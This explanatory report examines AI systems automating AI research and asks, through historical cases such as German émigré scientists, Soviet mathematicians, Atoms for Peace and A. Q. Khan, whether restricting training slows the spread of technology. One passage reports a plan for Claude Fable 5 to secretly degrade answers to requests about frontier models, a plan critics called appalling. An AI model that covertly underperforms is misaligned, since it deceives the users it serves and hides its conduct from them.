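AI systems might also replace researchers directly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none is at level 5. At level 3 the model does large portions of the work under close direction. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

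Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. Outsiders cannot easily check the result, and a company that sells AI models has an interest in a high score. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that public knowledge of this subject depends almost wholly on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that would help, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, rather than salaries. That share should rise if AI systems replace staff, but it could also rise if chips become cheaper and companies respond by buying many more of them.

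If the 26% of work that Claude leads is a share of working time, and Claude now does this part instantly while everything else takes as long as before, Anthropic would finish in 74% of the time, making it 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would add to this, but doubling the company's speed would require saving half of all working time. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

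Such findings partly depend on how the company measures its own speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR warns that staff surveys tend to be unreliable for measuring how much faster AI makes people work. It also argues that research could speed up considerably before AI systems can do all of it.

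In the same month as Anthropic's claim, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It adds to the labour available to OpenAI's researchers, but people still define its tasks, direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

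In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and separate credit for running experiments on chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

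Human experts rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but discarded them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the studies. Both finished with more than half of their AI model credit unspent.

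The agents did far better at the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help, except that the team fixed one software bug. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models and may get different results. Progress on narrower tasks has been fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models try to reproduce published results from the original code and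 data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were near the maximum.

It is also unclear how much of frontier development resembles an open-ended NeurIPS question. Some of the work is improving a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at tasks like this, including making small language models train faster. If most of the work at a frontier company is like that, agents could replace more of its staff than the two rejected papers suggest.

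For now, agents seem best at the work of the engineers whom conference counts tend to miss, and worst at deciding which question to pursue and when to give up on an approach. People who can make those decisions may become more valuable as agents take over the rest of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better AI systems do more work per unit of compute and also reduce the share of human-only tasks. Until that share is close to zero, those tasks limit the overall pace of research. At Anthropic, for example, Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

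### Who gains from automated research

Automation could weaken any control that relies on restricting access to trained people. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a possible future in which a 100-person company does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. A country with a few capable research leaders could then run a serious laboratory without a large supply of graduates, and foreign universities' refusal to admit its students would matter less.

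However, that country would need AI researchers, and the supply of those depends on models and chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an AI system becomes able to do everything that a human researcher does, and total research labour is then:

L = H + (A × K_inf)/c

*H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K_inf* is the compute available for running AI systems, and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. The leader's advantage in models is multiplied by its advantage in chips, so a country with algorithms half as good and half as many chips for running AI systems could run only a quarter as many AI researchers as its rival. A few hundred more graduates would barely change the total number of human and AI researchers.

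The leader's gain from all this labour again depends on the elasticity, *σ*. With 100 units of research compute and equal weights, as in the earlier example, ten times as many researchers would raise output 4.6-fold if *σ* were 2.58. If *σ* were 0.5, output would rise only 1.8-fold, and no number of AI researchers could more than double it without more chips for experiments.

Over time, better algorithms also let the leader run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu express the speed of improvement as θ × A^φ × F^λ. *F* is research effort, as before, and *θ* (theta) is the overall productivity of research. The exponent *φ* (phi) reflects whether new ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If labour and compute are substitutes,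 progress can become explosive without any new chips as long as *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu regard this as possible, though the evidence is mixed. If labour and compute are complements, an explosion without new chips would require *φ* alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the same explosion without AI.

In the first case, the leading developer could pull so far ahead that others could never catch up by training people. In the second, its lead would grow roughly as fast as it could add chips. Either way, training more researchers would help a country less than it does today, unless it also had good models and plenty of compute.

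A model's owner can also refuse to let others use it for research, which is easier than keeping a rival's students out of every good university. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model's answers worse, without telling the user, whenever a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that other critics feared it would obstruct academic work. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within two days, but The Next Web (2026) notes that it kept the restriction. The company argued that the limits avoid helping those most willing to break its terms, according to Fortune (2026).

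Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in China, though developers there had found ways to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model. They can still use open-weight models or their own, so they lose whatever advantage Fable 5 has over the best model they can run themselves. They also need enough chips to run that model on a large scale.

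## What knowledge moves with researchers, and what moves without them?

A developer who cannot use a foreign company's best model can still read papers, run open-weight models and hire the company's former staff. Each route supplies different knowledge. Limits on training and travel matter most for what a newcomer can learn only from another person.

### What papers leave out

Failed experiments are probably the largest omission from published papers. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 changes to its training method and keeps five. Its paper describes the five, and any competent reader can copy them. A rival who wants to go further may spend months on some of the other 45, which a former employee would know to skip. An idea that failed on a small model may work on a larger one, so this knowledge goes out of date, and someone who left the laboratory last month is a better guide than someone who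 left two years ago.

An experienced builder also knows what to do when a training run goes wrong. Engineers watch a measure of the model's error, which should fall fairly steadily. If it jumps or stops falling, the cause may be a faulty chip, bad data, a poorly chosen setting or a mistake in the code, and these can look alike at first. Someone who has seen the pattern before may soon know whether to wait, go back to a saved copy of the model or start again. If 20,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a team that takes a week to find the cause wastes about $6.7 million.

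The order of the work matters too. Some choices can wait, but a team has to settle others before a large run starts, because changing them later would mean starting again. Experienced people have a sense of which small tests predict the result of a full-size run.

Some of this knowledge can be written down, and an employee could easily copy a list of failed experiments. Judging a troubled training run takes tacit skill learned through practice, and weapons designers depend on similar know-how. One engineer may understand the data and another the cluster, so a single recruit brings only part of what the team knew.

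Frontier laboratories publish too little for outsiders to measure how much this know-how matters. Better evidence comes from older sciences, where wars and collapsing states moved or isolated scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. Economists call such events natural experiments because researchers can compare the people affected with similar people who were not.

### The scientists whom Germany expelled

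In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered universities to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, among them Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber. Later, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some German universities and left others intact. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used the two events to compare the value of people with the value of buildings.

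The study compared the later output of departments that lost many scientists with that of departments that lost none, and did the same for bombed and undamaged universities. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differ), while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by only 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less almost 50 years after the dismissals.

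Waldinger cautions that research now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. A university can rebuild a lecture hall with local labour, but a developer that loses its supply of advanced chips may have no other supplier. Departments may have declined because they replaced good scientists with weaker ones, who then attracted weaker colleagues, so the result does not prove that they declined because know-how left with the scientists.

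*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* cites two other studies by Waldinger, which found that doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left Germany, but that the colleagues who stayed behind did not become less productive. This suggests that know-how passes more readily from teacher to student than between established colleagues. If AI research works the same way, refusing to supervise someone would deny them more know-how than refusing to let them work nearby.

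Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied what the United States gained. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, while émigré physicists often did classified work that left no patents. German chemistry was strong, so American inventors might have become more active in its specialities even without the émigrés. They therefore compared the émigrés' fields only with the fields of other German chemists, using 166 classes of US patents. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

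The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, or had to settle for ones that were not. Moser writes in a brief for the Cato Institute that she and her colleagues therefore predicted the émigrés' fields from the work that dismissed chemists had done before 1933, when those chemists had no reason to consider which research would later prosper in America. The estimated rise then grew to 71%, which suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields. Antisemitism is one likely reason. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

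The rise in patenting came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already active in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s, and their own collaborators became more inventive too. Counting each émigré as one extra chemist would leave out the people who learned from them. But much of this benefit took seven years or more to appear, which is a long time in AI.

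The émigrés were exceptional professors, comparable to today's academic stars, so an ordinary graduate who goes home would probably have a much smaller effect.

### Soviet mathematics after 1990

The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians largely separate from the West for most of its history. Officials opened letters from abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish in other countries. Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

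When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its 12,200 active mathematicians emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States. Those 336 had been far more productive than the colleagues they left behind. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not, before and after 1992.

The American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with that of the Soviet émigrés began to publish less and wrote fewer highly cited papers. The weaker ones became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so there is no sign that total American output in mathematics grew much. Borjas and Doran attribute this partly to a nearly fixed number of jobs. Full-time doctoral staff in mathematics departments that award PhDs rose only from 6,008 in 1990–91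 to 6,147 in 1994–95. The émigrés' students did better over their careers than other students at the same institutions, but students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-like subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

AI companies can create new positions more easily than mathematics departments could, but compute may limit them in a similar way. If a laboratory's chips are already fully in use, a new recruit can run experiments only by taking chip time from someone else.

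Borjas and Doran also found that the share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Much Soviet research had been available in English throughout the Cold War, because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. Even for papers published before the Soviet collapse, the share rose 40% above its earlier trend.

Some of this research had gone unnoticed. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961. Decades later, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, introduced him to a body of work on such problems.

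People can evidently make explicit knowledge more useful by telling others what exists and what is worth reading. But letters, phone calls, visits and emigration all became easier at about the same time, so the émigrés may account for only part of the 40%. Researchers today who have a search engine or a language model also depend less on other people for this guidance.

### The boycott after 1914

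*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the opposite case, in which contact ended. The First World War divided scientists into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists shut their former enemies out of most international conferences, and formally ended the boycott only in 1926. Journals also took longer to arrive. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took around 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100.

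Citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists were more likely unaware of the new work than refusing to cite their enemies, since citations to the enemy's pre-war papers showed no such fall.

The study then compared fields that had relied on leading foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on domestic research, such as American biology. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost far more than the rest.

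Iaria and colleagues also checked whether other effects of the war could explain the lower output. Using more than 6,500 obituaries, they found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died in disproportionate numbers. The result also held when they left out chemists, whom governments recruited to develop weapons.

The American biochemists were on the side that organised the boycott, so a country that cuts off a rival's scientists can harm its own. The study combines the effects of late journals and missed conversations, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from lack of personal contact. Papers now cross borders in seconds, and the closest modern equivalent to a journal that arrives 500 days late is a company that does not publish its methods. Most developers of notable models withhold their training code.

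### Readers, visitors and computers

People who already know a field can learn a new technique from reading alone, as the early history of computer weather forecasting shows. In 1950 Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann published the first weather forecasts calculated by an electronic computer. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how several countries then tried to produce their own.

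| Country | How it acquired the expertise | Its own suitable computer | Forecasts in operational use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developed the method at Princeton | 1955 | 1955 |
| Sweden | A leading scientist returned from the United States and invited former colleagues | 1953 | 1954 |
| Japan | Read the 1950 paper, then sent a researcher to Princeton for two years | 1959 | 1959 |
| United Kingdom | Already had experts in weather and computing | 1959 | 1965 |

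A group at Tokyo University published several papers on the method in 1950, the same year as the original. One member, Kanzaburo Gambo, wrote to Charney, the leader of the American project, and then worked in Princeton from 1952 to 1954. When he returned, he helped start a monthly seminar that spread what he had learned. But the Japanese weather agency had no suitable computer until 1959, when it began operational forecasting. In the meantime, limited career prospects at home led almost a dozen of the group's students to emigrate to American universities.

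Sweden did better because it had both people and machines. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had worked in the United States for years before he returned, and many of his former colleagues came to Stockholm as visiting fellows. When the US State Department signalled in 1948 that it would tightly control computer exports, Sweden built its own computer, based largely on von Neumann's design. In 1954 it used numerical weather forecasting during a military exercise, before the United States had an operational service.

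Yang's comparison covers only a few countries and cannot isolate one cause. Britain had expertise and, from 1959, a suitable computer, but took another six years. Its researchers had chosen a more demanding model, and the head of the programme had little enthusiasm for replacing human forecasters. Still, Japan's experience suggests that a capable group can learn a great deal from a paper and a single visitor, but may then have to wait years for a computer.

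Few countries have such a group ready in every subject. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, treating two topics as close if the same authors tended to write about both. Countries were more likely to specialise in a new topic within the next decade if they already specialised in topics close to it. China, for instance, had specialised in computer vision by the 2000s.

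Researchers everywhere could find most of these papers, so a country's existing expertise seems to affect what it can do with them. Funding and industry may also steer a country towards neighbouring topics, and the study does not separate these causes. A country is "specialised" in a topic here if the topic makes up a larger share of its papers than of the world's, which is a weak indicator of quality. The data end before the recent growth of large language models.

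### AI specialists who change employers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI staff as they moved among over 16,000 US firms. They estimated a production function to test whether a firm produced more when it hired AI staff from firms that had invested heavily in AI.

It did, and the gain was two to three times as large as for other information technology, after accounting for the number of workers. However, the gain was substantial only when staff came from firms that had few layers of management and experimented often. Staff from other firms brought little. Wang and colleagues argue that people in the first kind of firm work on more parts of a project and see what breaks when customers use it. To check that successful firms were not simply attracting better staff, they used differences in how strictly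 US states enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

These results are good evidence that useful know-how moves with people. But the study measures productivity, which can rise when a retailer's new recruit improves its sales forecasts, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned to train a frontier model.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* has the same limitation. Across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, the 10% of firms that hired the most AI staff received 55.8% of those changing employers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. A rise of one standard deviation in a firm's centrality in the network of job moves was associated with an increase of about 2.3% in its enterprise value (what the whole company is worth, including its debt) the following year.

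Investors may value a central firm because it learns from its recruits, or a promising firm may attract both recruits and investors. The measure is also a poor guide to the frontier, since JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US firms in 2022. The study identifies AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, so it can group someone who directs a large training run with someone who predicts loan defaults.

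Both studies therefore show how the use of AI spreads, but not how frontier capability does. The experience of the founders who left Google Brain and OpenAI suggests that experienced people can start a frontier laboratory elsewhere. But they also raised enormous sums for compute, and nobody can observe how they would have done without their old employers' know-how. In one chipmaking case, an engineer moved twice.

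### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of manufacturing technology at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making advanced chips. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

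Both of his new employers advanced quickly. In early 2015 Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre chips with a three-dimensional transistor design, some months before TSMC mass-produced its own version. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations of technology.) SMIC began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in 2019. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that the company had developed its technology from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which would normally take more than ten, but he stayed at SMIC. In 2022 outside analysts identified a chip made with its 7-nanometre process.

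Liang's jobs and the companies' products are documented, but how much he contributed has to be inferred. An expert analysis for TSMC's lawsuit found that Samsung's manufacturing processes had come to resemble TSMC's more closely with each generation. This is consistent with a transfer of know-how, but companies that solve the same physical problems with machines from the same suppliers may arrive at similar solutions independently. Liang's letter is weaker evidence still, because he wrote it during a dispute with his board and had reason to stress his achievements.

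Liang also had a great deal to work with at both companies. Samsung was already a leading maker of memory chips and had developed manufacturing technology jointly with IBM. SMIC had state funding, foreign equipment and former TSMC staff, whom it had been hiring since its early years. Liang himself credited more than 2,000 engineers. But he could not make up for every missing input. The Dutch government did not allow SMIC to buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so the company made its 7-nanometre chips with older machines and more steps, which is slower and more expensive.

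The case is famous because both companies succeeded. Engineers who moved and changed little don't get such attention. Generalizing from it would probably also overstate how much AI depends on individuals. A chip factory has to coordinate hundreds of physical steps, many of which behave slightly differently on each machine. But much of an AI developer's method is code, which a rival can copy exactly and run on similar chips.

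### Knowledge that needs no migrant

Papers, open weights, distillation and theft can all transfer AI capabilities to a country without anyone moving there, but they differ in what the recipient can do next.

A paper explains a method, but readers must carry it out themselves. Open weights provide a working model without a full account of how to make one. Anyone who runs the model needs to know its basic design but may learn little about its training data or the experiments its developers abandoned. Engineers who adapt the model to their own purposes get some practice in post-training but no experience of a large pre-training run.

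Distillation requires somewhat more skill, since the recipient has to train its own model. The student model may acquire abilities that the recipient's engineers could not have produced themselves, but the engineers do not learn how the teacher model came to have them.

Theft can transfer a wider range of knowledge. Stolen weights are much like open ones, though possibly more capable. Stolen code, internal documents and experiment records are more useful to a builder because they could include the list of 45 failures. Thieves can obtain some of the knowledge that a former employee would bring, but they would still need people to understand the records and adapt the code to a different cluster.

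Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. A doctorate takes many times as long, so a country that only wants to use a capable model can get one far sooner by downloading it than by training researchers. Stanford HAI reports that training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, which is about 1.5-fold over four months.

The real gap may be larger than four months, because companies can use their best models internally before releasing them, and a model that matches a rival on benchmarks may still do worse at other work. The four months also reflect the skill of the teams that build open models, including those at Alibaba and Moonshot, which have experienced researchers and large clusters. A country without such a team has access to these models only while others keep publishing them.

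Suppose a country downloads an open model that is four months behind the frontier, and developers everywhere then stop publishing weights. If the country cannot train a successor, it will be 28 months behind after two years. A country whose researchers can build the next model may also fall behind, especially if it lacks chips, but it can keep improving its models.

Building the next model may come to depend less on people. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents can already do much of the engineering by themselves. If open models become good at diagnosing failed training runs, anyone who downloads one will get some of the know-how that engineers now learn at a frontier company.

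## Did limits on training slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Governments have decided whom to teach about nuclear technology since the 1940s. The United States taught foreigners with few restrictions from the mid-1950s. It began to limit the most sensitive subjects only in the 1970s, when many other countries could teach them too. As a result, the evidence on what open training did is much better than the evidence on what strict limits would have done.

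### Atoms for Peace

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The US General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, later examined whether training foreigners in nuclear technology had helped anyone build a weapon. According to its report, *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979), about 40 foreign students took a basic course at a government-supported institute between 1948 and 1954. By the end of 1959, more than 2,500 people from 70 countries had trained, or were training, at government sites.

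The courses used only unclassified material, but a few hundred people learned about technologies that can produce material for weapons as well as fuel for power stations. Two government laboratories ran the most prominent programmes. Argonne, near Chicago, had an international school from 1955 to 1960 and a more advanced institute from 1960 to 1965. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had a year-long programme from 1959 to 1965. Argonne's school encouraged countries to send small groups whose members specialised in different subjects, so that each group could take home an understanding of the whole field.

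The three programmes enrolled 784 foreigners, counting anyone who attended two of them twice. Some of the countries they came from later built weapons.

| Country | Trainees, 1955–65 | Later built nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 121 | No |
| India | 73 | Yes |
| Italy | About 55 | No |
| Spain | 42 | No |
| West Germany | 41 | No |
| Brazil | 40 | No |
| Pakistan | 36 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 27 | No |
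| South Korea | 26 | No |
| Israel | 18 | Yes |
| South Africa | 16 | Yes, but dismantled them |

The number of trainees a country sent would have been a poor guide to whether it would build nuclear weapons. Japan sent the most and never built a weapon. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, which all did, together sent 143, fewer than one in five of the total. China and North Korea built weapons without sending anyone.

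Such counts also don't show how important a few individuals were. People who trained at Argonne later chaired Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission was still following its foreign trainees' careers, and was pleased that many had become leaders at home. By 1979 no agency routinely kept records of these careers.

The government closed the three programmes by 1965 for reasons unrelated to weapons. American universities were offering similar courses, and the government did not want to compete with them. Several foreign atomic energy agencies had also opened their own schools.

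### What GAO could not measure

GAO concluded that the contribution of American training to the spread of nuclear weapons "cannot be accurately estimated". Nobody could know what foreign students or their governments intended, and the US government had collected little information about the students. In 1977, 190 American universities and colleges offered 3,087 courses in nuclear science and engineering. Foreigners made up about 35% of the doctoral students in nuclear engineering, but no agency counted them by country.

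It was also unclear which subjects to restrict. GAO listed ten disciplines relevant to a weapons programme, including mathematics, chemistry and computer science. Of 1,153 people assigned to weapons work at the two American design laboratories, only 75 had a background in a nuclear speciality. A ban on teaching nuclear engineering would have missed most of the relevant skills. GAO cautioned that these people were refining advanced weapons in a country that had long produced the nuclear material, and that a new programme might depend more on nuclear specialists.

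Students whom the United States refused could have gone elsewhere. At least 23 other countries offered nuclear training, at government centres and at 78 universities and other academic institutions. West Germany alone had 28 such academic institutions.

One country's restraint could achieve little, as the fellowships of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) show. The IAEA, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that it is not put to military use, awarded 5,713 fellowships between 1958 and 1976. GAO identified 65 that covered a technology that can produce weapons material. Indians received 14 of these, more than any other nationality. The United States hosted only five of the 65, all before 1970, while Italy and West Germany together hosted 32.

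In 1977 the IAEA adopted a joint rule that it would provide training in sensitive technologies only if the student's country accepted international safeguards, such as inspections, at the facilities that would benefit. Within the IAEA's own programme, students could not avoid the rule by choosing a different host. But the rule came three years after India's first nuclear test and did not cover students who arranged their own training.

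Stricter limits would also have caused diplomatic and commercial problems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives its members a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology, so a country that refused to teach them risked being accused of breaking the treaty. In 1977 the State Department asked for about $162,000 in charges to be waived on a course for Iranians, because it hoped American firms would sell Iran six to eight reactors. The course began in 1978 and ended early the next year, when Iran stopped paying for it.

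GAO did not determine whether training had a large effect on the spread of nuclear weapons or almost none. It recommended that the government consider limiting foreigners' access to some unclassified research and giving preference to people from countries that had joined the treaty.

### Know-how that can die out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit as well as explicit knowledge, and that the tacit knowledge can disappear. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a country that later wanted weapons would have to reinvent some of the craft. A ban on nuclear tests could have a similar effect.

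Much of the two researchers' evidence comes from countries that had a description of a working weapon and still struggled to copy it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it, according to the researchers' newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it.

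It is hard to tell how much limits on training contributed to the Soviet delay, because the country was recovering from a devastating war and had to build an entire industry to produce fissile material, which would have taken years even with perfect know-how.

An American case separates the two problems better. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a journal published by the CIA, Livermore's designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first laboratory, at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Inexperience was probably only part of the reason, because they had deliberately tried designs very different from those of Los Alamos.

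Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but rarely stops it. American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. A country that wants only a first, crude weapon needs much less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly.

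Atoms for Peace did not teach weapons design, so newcomers had to learn it themselves. Dennis points out that they also needed experience in older fields such as metallurgy and experimental physics. Foreign universities and laboratories could provide much of this experience.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the participants were David Pipkorn, David Dobson and Robert Selden, three physicists with recent doctorates. Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work lasted from spring 1964 to spring 1967.

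Officials treated the experiment as a success. A State Department notice said that the three had produced a workable design, and the Livermore scientist who introduced their briefings said the same. Dobson later recalled that a senior colleague had assured him the design would have worked.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that censors removed most of the laboratory's technical evaluation before releasing it, and that the few remaining sentences suggest the physicists were too confident. He argues that nobody outside the government can tell whether the design failed, but that there is no good public evidence that it succeeded. The documents released since then repeat the favourable verdict without the evaluation behind it.

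Even a complete success would not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because a design on paper is far from a finished weapon. The Livermore scientist also put the participants in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. If he was right, a country would need good universities, or access to another country's, before it could repeat the experiment.

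### Students who went home

In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) finds that countries whose nuclear weapons programmes succeeded, or made significant progress, almost always relied on their own nationals as scientists and seldom recruited foreigners for important work. They sent many of their first nuclear scientists abroad for training, brought them home, and then trained the next generation themselves. Carrigan finds this pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s and later in India, Pakistan, Iraq and Iran.

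The United States is an exception, since Enrico Fermi, Edward Teller and other leading figures in its wartime project had come from Europe. But they were refugees or immigrants who had settled in the United States. A government that tries to hire foreign experts for a secret programme has to persuade them to move and then trust them.

South Africa fits the pattern well. By the 1950s it had scientists educated in South Africa who understood nuclear theory but had never run a nuclear programme. In the early 1960s the country sent students abroad, some to nuclear facilities under Atoms for Peace. Five future heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, and at least one, J. W. de Villiers, later led the Atomic Energy Board. Waldo Stumpf, another head of the board, had worked on a civilian reactor programme in Karlsruhe, West Germany.

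These men brought home experience that South African universities could not have given them at the time. An American ban might have slowed the programme, but South Africans could also learn elsewhere, as Stumpf did. South Africa could also have relied on slower trial and error, though nobody knows how many years that would have added.

Carrigan's evidence has a more general weakness. She starts with countries that made progress towards a weapon and looks back at how they trained their scientists. Many other countries, such as Japan and Spain, also sent people abroad to train but built no nuclear weapons. Foreign training may be common among successful programmes simply because it was common everywhere.

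A government that wanted to deny training only to future nuclear powers would have had to identify them early. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. The magazine Asterisk names them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually acquired nuclear weapons.

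If the United States had barred people from those eight countries from the start, it would have kept 283 people out of the Argonne and Oak Ridge programmes. Of these, 176 (62%) came from countries that never built a weapon. It would still have admitted all 36 Pakistanis.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan's career shows what one returning expert can bring home. He left Pakistan in 1961 and studied in West Berlin, Delft in the Netherlands and Leuven in Belgium, where he completed a doctorate in engineering in 1972. He then worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to make reactor fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, and he soon returned to work on producing material for weapons.

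Like Carrigan's scientists, Khan learned abroad and went home. But his government had not sent him, so a rule aimed at state-sponsored students would have missed him. His universities taught him engineering that he could have learned in many countries, while only a few employers in the world could have given him the experience he gained in the Netherlands. Limiting what he could see at work would have been much better targeted than refusing to admit him as a student.

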